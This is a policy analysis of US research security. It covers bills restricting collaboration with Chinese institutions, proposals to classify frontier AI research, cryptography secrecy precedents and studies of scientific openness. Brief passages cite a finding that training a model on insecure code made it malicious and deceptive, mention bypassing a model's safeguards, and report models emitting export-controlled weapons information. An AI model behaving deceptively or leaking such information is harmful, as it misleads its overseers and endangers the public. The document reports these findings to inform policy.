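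The wording of H.R. 5253 and S. 2755 may be weaker than the sponsors intended. The bills would withhold money awarded for the "specific purposes of conducting fundamental research in collaboration with a covered entity". Most joint papers come from grants that an agency awarded for the research itself, and the Chinese colleague joined later. A university could argue that these grants were not awarded for the specific purpose of collaborating with a covered entity.

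### What the Pentagon already does

The Pentagon has gone further than most other agencies without a new act as broad as SAFE or SIRA. Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act led it to publish a list of foreign institutions that it connects with improper technology transfer or talent recruitment. According to a summary of research security measures by the Association of American Universities (AAU), the law now prohibits Pentagon funding for universities that conduct fundamental research with listed institutions. The 2026 defence act extended this restriction and continued a ban on funding where an individual receives support from a listed institution.

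Pentagon programme managers also use a risk matrix, a table showing which foreign ties in a proposal call for further action. It began as a way to judge projects individually. The Select Committee reports that the updated version restricts collaboration with organisations on US government lists, which moves it closer to a flat ban.

China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also added some of China's most prominent universities to its list. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in the subject, but the addition matters because the Pentagon can, without asking Congress, widen the reach of any law that relies on the list.

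In October 2026 the Pentagon moved to enforce its rules, ordering 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding, according to Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar: Pentagon Research Security Audits Protect U.S. Technological Dominance* (2026) reports that more than 80 collaborations ended, or roughly three per university. This was quick compared with NASA's record, and it suggests that an agency willing to threaten a university's funding doesn't need much more power from Congress.

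### The SAFE Research Act and the universities' reply

The most ambitious bill so far was the SAFE Research Act, which the House included in its version of the 2026 defence bill. It would have stopped every federal research agency from supporting researchers with broadly defined ties to "hostile foreign entities". The Defense Department would have kept the list of those entities, according to *ICYMI* by COSSA, a group of social science associations. The ties could go back five years. The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) says they included research agreements, study abroad programmes, conference participation and university facilities abroad.

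In a joint letter in October 2025, AAU and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) asked Congress to drop the act. Their best example concerned foreign students whose US visas require them to go home after their studies. If one of these students returned to China and took a university job there, their American supervisor could lose federal funding for continuing to work with them.

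The associations also objected to punishing researchers for collaborations that were lawful at the time. They doubted that agencies could enforce the act, because many research security staff had just lost their jobs. They argued that joint research shows the United States where China is ahead, so cutting it off "foists a blindfold" on American science. This argument is plausible, but the letter gives no example of a Chinese advance that Americans learned about through joint research.

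Other parts of the letter are less convincing. The associations told Congress, without offering evidence, that existing safeguards "are working", but the committee's findings at NASA suggest that at least one agency's were not. The associations also defended co-authorship as a way to credit someone for a dataset or an earlier result, which scientists normally do with a citation. If universities are adding people to papers as a courtesy, the committee can fairly question what co-authorship on those papers means.

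In separate recommendations on the same defence bill, AAU and APLU supported extending the Pentagon's existing research security policy, so the letter should not be read as opposition to every ban. The associations evidently accept a published list at one agency, but they object when the list becomes very long, covers past conduct, or applies to every contact a university has with China.

Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the final bill in December 2025. The Senate had never included it. The American Institute of Physics notes that the American Physical Society had opposed the act along with the university groups.

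The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, did not ask for a ban on partners either. It answered the White House science office's request for ideas that same month in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025). FDD warned that China exploits foreign research and that academic openness "introduces risk" and "must be paired with research security". Its remedies were mainly better computer security, more money for basic research, and large national science projects. It also wanted foreign-born students at American universities to get priority for green cards, and developers of open-source AI to get access to national datasets. It did not propose narrowing the exclusion.

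### A joint AI paper under the SIRA Act

In May 2026 Representative Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Senator Jim Banks introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act. In the committee's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026), Moolenaar said it would turn the Trump administration's existing actions into law. The bill has no five-year look-back and applies only to activities under a federal award, so it avoids two of the universities' main objections to the SAFE Research Act.

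Suppose the lab working on cheaper training has an NSF grant, and the supervisor wants to write a paper with a professor at Beihang University in Beijing. Beihang is one of the Seven Sons of National Defense and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Under current export rules, that listing doesn't prevent joint fundamental research.

Under the SIRA Act, the lab could not use the grant for the project with Beihang. The bill defines research collaboration to include co-authorship, shared data and software, visiting scholars, and joint supervision of students. Adding a French co-author would not get around the ban, though it might at NASA. NSF could grant a waiver if the work were essential to a clearly defined scientific, public health or national security purpose and could not reasonably go ahead without Beihang. Many groups study cheaper training, so the supervisor would probably not get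 a waiver.

The supervisor might instead pay for the joint work with a charity's money. The bill's text seems to allow this, because it prohibits the use of federal funds and covers activities "conducted as part of a federally funded research award". But the committee's NASA report describes the bill more broadly, as a ban on what people may do while working under a federal award. A cautious university lawyer would want the White House science office, which would write the guidance, to say which reading is right.

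It is also unclear whether the ban would cover the Chinese doctoral student. It extends to any "individual associated with" a listed organisation, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. If the student took a first degree at Beihang and has no remaining ties there, the ban wouldn't apply under NASA's approach. But an agency could read "associated" more widely, and the student might then have to leave the project. The law firm Choate (2026) expects universities would have to screen students as well as co-authors and visitors.

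The bill has no exception for papers with very long author lists, though the committee left such papers out of its own NASA count. A federally funded physicist could break the law by co-authoring a paper with hundreds of people if one of them is at a listed university. The bill also defines "National Laboratory" but never uses the term, so the drafting may be unfinished.

If the SIRA Act did stop the Beihang paper, the Beihang professor would miss out only on the know-how that the American lab doesn't publish. The lab would lose the professor's ideas and labour, which the committee tends not to count.

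The bill's prospects are uncertain. AIP's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026) lists six Republican co-sponsors in the House and no Democrats. In October, Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the bill, and the House Select Committee on the CCP published its rebuttal of the usual objections. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

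Sponsors of such bills often try to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the 2027 bill by mid-October. The House included the SAFE Research Act in its version a year earlier, but the act still failed, so a measure in one chamber's version may not become law.

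### The NeurIPS dispute

NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, applied American lists too broadly when it added a sanctions clause to its handbook on 23 March 2026. NeurIPS said that US law required it to reject papers from sanctioned institutions. The clause referred to a database that, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), includes dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies affected.

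*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reports that Chinese organizations reacted within four days. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott, and the China Association for Science and Technology stopped paying for Chinese scholars to attend. The association also said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers when evaluating researchers. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned.

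On 27 March NeurIPS apologised and changed the policy. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The corrected rule applies to a much narrower list, aimed mainly at terrorists and drug traffickers. But in April The Wire China found that the fallout had continued, with Chinese bodies withholding travel money and some scientists refusing to help oversee peer review.

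NeurIPS is a private conference and was not applying any of the bills in the table, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about them. It suggests that organisations sometimes read a list more strictly than the law requires, because turning away a Chinese author feels safer than risking a penalty. It also shows that China can retaliate, and that withdrawing a restriction may not end the retaliation. The corrected policy lets Huawei's researchers submit papers again. Under the SIRA Act, an American with a federal grant could still read those papers and discuss them at the conference, but could not use the grant to write new papers with Huawei's researchers.

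## Proposals to restrict publication of frontier AI research

The most direct way to narrow the exclusion is to prevent publication, which bans on Chinese partners don't do. Some AI safety researchers have worked out how the government might do this for frontier AI. By late 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already persuaded AI companies to hold back cryptography research.

### A classification scheme for AI

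*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines what it would take to make some AI research secret by law. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from malicious users and foreign rivals, and to slow the arrival of AI systems that people can't control. Mark and Scher present classification as one of two example policies and do not say that either should be a priority. The other is government approval before a company releases a model. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

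Mark and Scher compare AI chips to the fissile material in a bomb and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Their proposal would therefore cover the discoveries that make more capable models possible, but they give no list of topics or threshold. Congress would give certain agencies the power to classify different kinds of research, including work outside government. Anyone who published classified research before an agency declassified it would face penalties like those for publishing other secrets. The Chinese doctoral student's project on cheaper training would be an obvious candidate for classification because it is an advance in algorithms.

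No agency now has the power to restrict publication of frontier AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher expect judges to apply the same standard to AI. They doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict what people can have.

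Mark and Scher also worry about speed. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft rule and another 90 to review the final one, with a month or two of public comment in between. If the agency wants to collect information from companies, it needs approval, and the steps they list for getting it take 208 days before the budget office begins its own 60-day review. They want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures. But BIS learned from public comment in 2018 that its list of AI technologies covered most of computer science, and an agency that skipped public comment could make the same mistake without the public knowing.

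### The Gladstone plan and later proposals

In early 2024, Gladstone AI, a small American company, wrote an action plan on advanced AI that the State Department had commissioned but did not adopt as policy. Gladstone proposed a new federal agency to license large training runs. Its best-known proposal on publication was that the government consider making the release of powerful models' weights a crime, possibly punishable by prison.

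A ban on releasing weights would still let researchers publish a paper explaining how they trained the model. It would also be easier to defend in court. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are billions of numbers that only a machine can use. Even if judges disagreed, a licensing system could survive a legal challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to appeal in court, and required the government to justify each refusal.

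In November 2025, Scher and other MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement that would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. The proposals closest to taking effect came from the NSA a year later and cover only cryptography.

### What the government can already keep secret

Ordinary classification doesn't cover a dangerous discovery that an AI company makes with its own money, staff and computers. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. President Reagan's NSDD-189 relies on classification to protect sensitive work, but it was written for government-funded research.

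The government can also restrict publication by contract. A company that wants federal money or access to classified information may agree to let an agency approve its papers. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Someone who signs such an agreement gives up much of the protection an independent researcher has against restrictions on publishing.

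The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, restricts information by subject. "All data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it, whether it comes from a government physicist or a professor with no federal funding. Mark and Scher use the Act as their model for AI.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to any technology, but only when someone files a patent application. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year and can renew the order indefinitely. Several thousand orders are in force, some on inventions that the government neither funded nor owns. But the Act doesn't cover a lab that publishes a paper without seeking a patent,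 so it is a poor way to restrict publication of AI research.

Secrecy orders can also come too late to keep research secret. In 1987 the Army had the patent office issue one for a method, invented by three Israeli researchers, of proving who you are without revealing your password. The researchers had already presented the method at conferences, and the office soon withdrew the order.

### The First Amendment

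Congress could extend the atomic approach to AI, but to stop people from publishing, the government would have to overcome the courts' presumption against prior restraints. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Classifying an AI paper would therefore not be enough by itself to block its publication.

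Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat these words as the test that a ban on AI research must meet. The test is less settled than they suggest, because only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, but any government lawyer would still have to prepare for it.

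The government did once win a temporary ban on publication. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents, but the government argued that the material was secret under the Atomic Energy Act. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article because he feared it might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner, though he didn't think readers could build one from it. About six months later a local newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the judge was right.

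The judge in this case was considering a weapon that had already been tested, and a statute in which Congress had named the subject. Supporters of AI secrecy could still cite the case, because a paper on cheaper training might also help a rival move faster. But Mark and Scher concede that AI has produced no comparable demonstration of destruction, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint on the basis of speculative risks, even existential ones.

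The Bernstein litigation is closer to AI because it concerned computer code. Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued. The district court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved most encryption from the arms export rules to the EAR, and Bernstein continued the case against the Commerce Department. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with him, two to one.

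The victory is weaker than people often assume, because the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. Mark and Scher add that the court rejected the idea that compiled object code is speech, but the panel expressed no opinion on that. The case therefore gives less support than they suggest to their view that weights are unprotected. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, though it allowed judges to take account of what the code does.

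### Which AI findings might meet the test

Stewart's test depends less on a result's field than on what a reader could do with the result and how soon. The table applies the test to six kinds of finding. The judgements are rough, since no court has ruled on any of them.

| Finding | Could the government block it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A practical attack on encryption in wide use, with working code | Possibly | Readers could use it at once, and nobody can take back stolen data |
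| Complete instructions for making a virus that could cause a pandemic | Possibly | The harm could be enormous, though the government would have to show that the instructions work |
| A way around the safeguards of one company's model | Probably not | The company can usually fix the flaw, unless anyone can download the model |
| A method for training models with less computing power | No | Any harm depends on what many other people do later |
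| An argument that a certain design could lead to uncontrollable AI | No | The danger is speculative |
| Evidence that a common training method makes models deceptive | No | Developers need the warning |

The test would allow secrecy for a few dangerous results, several of them in biology or cryptography rather than AI. It would not allow the government to impose the general secrecy on algorithmic progress that Mark and Scher's comparison with nuclear science implies. They think commercial research might get less protection than academic research, but that would not help the government much if a company's scientists had written an ordinary scientific paper.

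### The voluntary review of the 1980s

A similar argument arose over cryptography after academics began to make important discoveries in the mid-1970s, in a field that the NSA had largely had to itself. In 1977, an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its members might break the arms export rules by presenting their work. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using those rules to require licenses for scientific papers on cryptography would be unconstitutional. That year, the Patent Office also imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it after his university protested.

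The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then appealed publicly to the researchers. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold a paper but couldn't require it. Davida was in the group and dissented.

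Some authors took part, and the NSA seems to have objected only rarely. Others ignored the scheme, and academic cryptography kept growing. The scheme's weakness was obvious in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish two encryption methods by its scientist Ralph Merkle. Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. But someone who had been sent the paper for review passed it to an activist, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

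Secrecy lasted much longer when only a company and the NSA knew the result. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing a government encryption standard discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the technique secret. Two Israeli academics rediscovered it and published it around 1990. In the meantime, designers elsewhere had produced ciphers that it could break, including Japan's FEAL. The years of secrecy may have benefited the NSA a good deal, but not the people who relied on the weaker ciphers.

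### The joint statement of December 2026

AI companies were still publishing attacks on cryptography in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

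On 5 December Anthropic (2026) released a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

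This looks a lot like the IBM case, except that the companies have told the public that the weaknesses exist. Their statement doesn't mention a government order. The companies say the threat is not immediate, so the government might have struggled to get an order, although the NSA may know of dangers that the companies left out.

The NSA was asking for much more than silence about particular findings. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, the agency was considering three measures:

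- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking results
- limits on customers' ability to use AI models to find weaknesses in encryption

The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the administration asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every lab complied. The pause can't have stopped all publication, because on 30 November Anthropic released new results on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards.

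Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant its proposals as formal requirements or who would enforce them. If Mark and Scher are right that classifying AI research needs a new law, the NSA could not impose a general scheme by itself. But it may not need to, because a company that hopes to release its next model has a strong reason to agree to its proposals. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the cooperation on encryption.

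The Supreme Court has held that officials may not use threats to suppress speech indirectly, but someone has to sue to enforce that rule, and the companies seem unlikely to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast that the government was right to make these decisions about encryption. The scientists whose papers go unpublished, and the outsiders who might have read them, have less say than researchers had in the study group of 1980.

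Companies that withhold the methods also lose the fundamental research exclusion for them. The Commerce Control List already covers some code-breaking technology, so explaining the methods to a foreign colleague could be a deemed export, although a BIS licence exception for encryption may cover many of a company's own employees. Requiring clearances would be stricter still. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could be barred from seeing their own work if it were classified. A first look at papers, without the power to block them, would be less strict and might leave the exclusion intact.

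### What secrecy would cost

Most critics accept that a company should sometimes keep an attack quiet while people fix their systems. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with the NSA but objects to slowing the research itself, which a pause would do (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her in their statement. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her distinction is sensible and is standard practice among security researchers.

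A pause also works only if others can't make the same discovery. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, and two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months. That suggests a third could too, perhaps in China. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Intelligence officials reasonably reply that China might steal unfinished work from an American lab and make the discovery sooner, but that is a better argument for guarding the lab than for stopping its research.

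Stopping publication may not keep a finding from the public if a commercial model can rediscover it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which researchers asked models from four American developers plain questions. Every model produced information on at least one type of weapon or military equipment that would probably need an arms export licence. A secrecy law for AI research would therefore have to restrict what models output as well as what scientists write. Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening their models' safeguards against new attacks on encryption, and the NSA's third proposal would push companies to strengthen them further.

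Outsiders also catch mistakes. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, cites the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 so that the government could read encrypted messages when authorized. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside government, found a serious flaw in it. Castro also cites an NSA-influenced method for generating cryptographic keys, which was an official standard until the government withdrew it after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. Since the NSA both protects American codes and breaks other people's, these cases are good reasons not to let it be the only judge of cryptographic research.

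AI-generated results probably need more checking than most. When Anthropic published its July attacks, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explained how outsiders could test them. The HAWK attack was easy to test because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to test. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that it proves the right thing. The NSA has plenty of mathematicians who could check secret results, but the engineers who must decide how urgently to replace their encryption would have to trust the agency's findings.

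For research on AI itself, the biggest loss could be in safety. Mark and Scher cite a 2025 experiment which found that training a model to write insecure code sometimes made it malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. An official might reasonably want to classify this finding, because it shows how to make a model dangerous. Yet any developer could make the same mistake, and publishing the result alerted all of them, including those in China. Safety research also overlaps with research that makes models more capable. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and companies then used it to turn language models into useful chatbots. If an agency classified methods that improve frontier models, it would have to exempt much safety research or stop companies from sharing it.

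## Tests of openness: the China Initiative and wartime secrecy

Supporters and critics of the exclusion mostly agree that openness is good for science, but they disagree about whether it is good for the United States, since China can use the same open system. NSDD-189 and the universities that defend it assume that openness benefits the United States. Researchers have tried to test this assumption by studying periods when scientific exchange suddenly became harder. The most recent began in 2018, when the government started investigating scientists over their ties to China.

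### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Few of the cases included espionage charges, and many concerned researchers who had not told a federal agency about Chinese jobs or income. The department brought 77 cases, by one count, and ended the programme in early 2022. The best-known defendant, the MIT engineer Gang Chen, lost his laboratory and his research group after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

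The NIH, which funds medical research, had begun its own inquiries in August 2018 with a letter to universities about undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021 the inquiries had involved 214 scientists, and about 90 per cent of the cases concerned China.

Neither campaign changed the exclusion. An American professor could legally do the same work with the same Chinese colleagues as before, so the episode mainly shows what happens when researchers see such work as risky. A narrower exclusion would add new legal risks, and some researchers would presumably react the same way. But a clear rule about a few partners might frighten researchers less than the prospect of arrest.

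### American scientists with Chinese colleagues

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. They measured how each group's output changed after the NIH letter. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in funding, should cancel out.

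The scientists with Chinese colleagues published about 2 per cent fewer biomedical papers than expected, and citations to their papers fell by about 10 per cent. The decline began in 2019, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. The people under investigation were also far too few to move the average by that much. In interviews, scientists described losing students from China and avoiding new projects with Chinese colleagues.

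This study's main weakness is that it relies on citations. Another study found that researchers in China were citing American work less in these years, and scientists with Chinese colleagues probably had more Chinese readers to lose. Some of the 10 per cent drop may therefore reflect a smaller audience rather than worse research. This study also covers only the life sciences, where laboratories work quite differently from those in AI.

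Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, looked at science and engineering more widely. They matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign colleagues were all elsewhere. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese colleagues received 17.5 per cent less federal money a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the others. The losses were concentrated in the fields closest to US-China competition, including engineering and computing.

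Many scientists responded by changing their research topics. This protected their funding on average, but it didn't help scientists who were in the most sensitive fields, of Asian descent, or early in their careers. Li and colleagues counted grants awarded, not applications, so they can't say how often agencies rejected applicants or how often scientists stopped applying. The distinction matters for policy because agencies should reject applicants who hide Chinese salaries, whereas it is simply a loss when honest scientists give up on federal grants.

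### Fear and departures

Surveys suggest that many scientists did want to avoid federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of this group feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form, so requiring more forms could deter more researchers from applying. Yet 89 per cent of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

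The respondents were not a random sample. An Asian American scholars' group had commissioned the survey, and frightened people had more reason to answer it. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the likely biases exaggerate the effect, though two similar surveys gave much the same results. Also, respondents who thought about leaving did not necessarily leave.

They therefore also tracked departures, by looking for scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American address and later from a foreign one. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford research centre SCCEI's summary of the published study, reports 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. Two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China. According to the summary, departures rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began.

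That makes the change look more sudden than it was. By 2018 the number of junior scientists returning to China each year was already four to five times its level in the late 2000s, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields. Throughout this period, China was offering better salaries and laboratories. The study also reports the number of scientists who returned, not the share, so some of the growth reflects the larger number of Chinese scientists working in America.

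Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that the trouble started even earlier. They used 129,223 online CVs of people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019. From 2016, students with Chinese names became 15 per cent less likely to choose an American university, compared with other students. Those who did come became 4 per cent less likely to take their first job in the United States. The decline in enrolment was larger among graduates of top universities. By a rough estimate, the United States lost 5,760 Chinese doctoral students in four years. Most seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries rather than stayed in China.

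The study relies on CVs posted online, which tend to belong to more successful researchers, and on names, which are an imperfect guide to ethnicity. The larger problem is that it measures the combined effect of everything that changed after 2016, including campaign speeches, visa rules and prosecutions. Flynn and colleagues think perceived hostility explains more than any single policy. The effects began before the initiative, reached Chinese Americans with no professional ties to China, and were stronger at universities in Republican-leaning states. If Flynn and colleagues are right, the effect of narrowing the exclusion would depend partly on how politicians talked about it.

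### What two world wars show about secrecy

The First World War broke scientific exchange much more completely. Foreign journals stopped arriving, and the Allies boycotted German and Austrian scientists into the 1920s. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on leading research at home. Both groups lived through the war, so the comparison accounts for much of the war's general disruption. After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign research published less in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations.

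This is good evidence that scientists need access to the best work, wherever it comes from. It has little bearing on a ban on joint research with Chinese universities, because Americans could still download a Chinese AI paper on the day it appeared. It is more relevant to limits on publication, which would keep papers from readers. Such limits might do damage faster in AI, where researchers often build on results only a few months old. But they would also harm Chinese readers of American papers, which some supporters of secrecy want.

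The secrecy orders of the Second World War more closely resemble a classification scheme. The US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross compared the affected inventions and fields with similar ones that were not covered by the orders, and followed them after the war. He found that the orders mostly kept the inventions out of public view. They also made the inventions harder to turn into products, and reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them.

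Gross's study isolates the effect of secrecy better than most, because the inventions already existed and the main difference was who could learn about them. The comparison isn't perfect, since officials chose to keep secret the inventions that looked most important to the war. Patent records also can't measure the value of keeping inventions from Germany and Japan, which was the purpose of the orders.

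The finding that secrecy slows later work probably applies to AI, because new training methods usually build on older ones. The harm may well be greater in AI, since a delay of three or four years spans several generations of models. The benefit of secrecy may also be smaller, because a secret AI method may give only a few months' lead, whereas a wartime radar design stayed useful for years.

### Chinese AI researchers in America

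Much of the case for openness is that American research needs people from abroad. When JASON wrote its first report in 2019, American computer science departments already depended on foreign students. In 1995 they had about as many foreign as American full-time graduate students, and by 2015 they had 45,970 foreign students and 12,539 Americans. About 83 per cent of Chinese students finishing science and engineering doctorates had firm plans to stay in the United States. But JASON noticed signs that fewer were coming and fewer were staying.

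The best recent evidence on AI is encouraging for the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. Six years later, after the China Initiative, the pandemic and several rounds of visa restrictions, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. The sample is small and leaves out anyone who was deterred from coming.

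The record on arrivals is weaker. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of leading NeurIPS authors at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Hvylya's *America's Brain Drain Accelerates as One Rival Quietly Pulls Its Scientists Back*, a news article citing The Economist, reports that the proportion of the conference's researchers with first degrees from China who had remained there rose from about a third in 2019 to more than two-thirds in 2025.

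A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer people. China now produces far more AI researchers than it did in 2019, so the United States could have attracted as many as before while most of the additional researchers stayed in China. Better jobs there would have kept some of them at home regardless of US policy.

Across science as a whole, the share of Chinese graduates who stay in the United States appears to be falling gradually. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that more than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later, compared with about 83 per cent of more recent graduates. The next generation may be less keen to stay. In a survey described in ICAS's *Coming Home*, Chinese students in science and technology were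 roughly evenly split between staying and returning. The result is a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict how many will leave, because students often change their plans when they see job offers.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's first five research papers. It used OpenAlex, the same database that congressional staff had used to count joint papers. Of the 201 authors with identifiable employers, 111 had studied and worked only in China. Another 49 had some American affiliation, but 31 of these had spent just one year in the United States.

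The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 covering seven papers and 356 authors. The share who had worked or studied only in China was about the same, at 53.5 per cent, but it was only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper. The 80 authors with American ties had the most citations on average, and most of them were now in China. Zegart and Johnston concluded that the United States fails to keep researchers it trains, and that China trains many more who never needed to go to the United States.

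Both sides can use these figures. If over half the authors never left China, a narrower exclusion at American universities could not have stopped them from acquiring their skills. But a few experienced people with American training could bring back a good deal of tacit knowledge and teach the rest of a company's staff.

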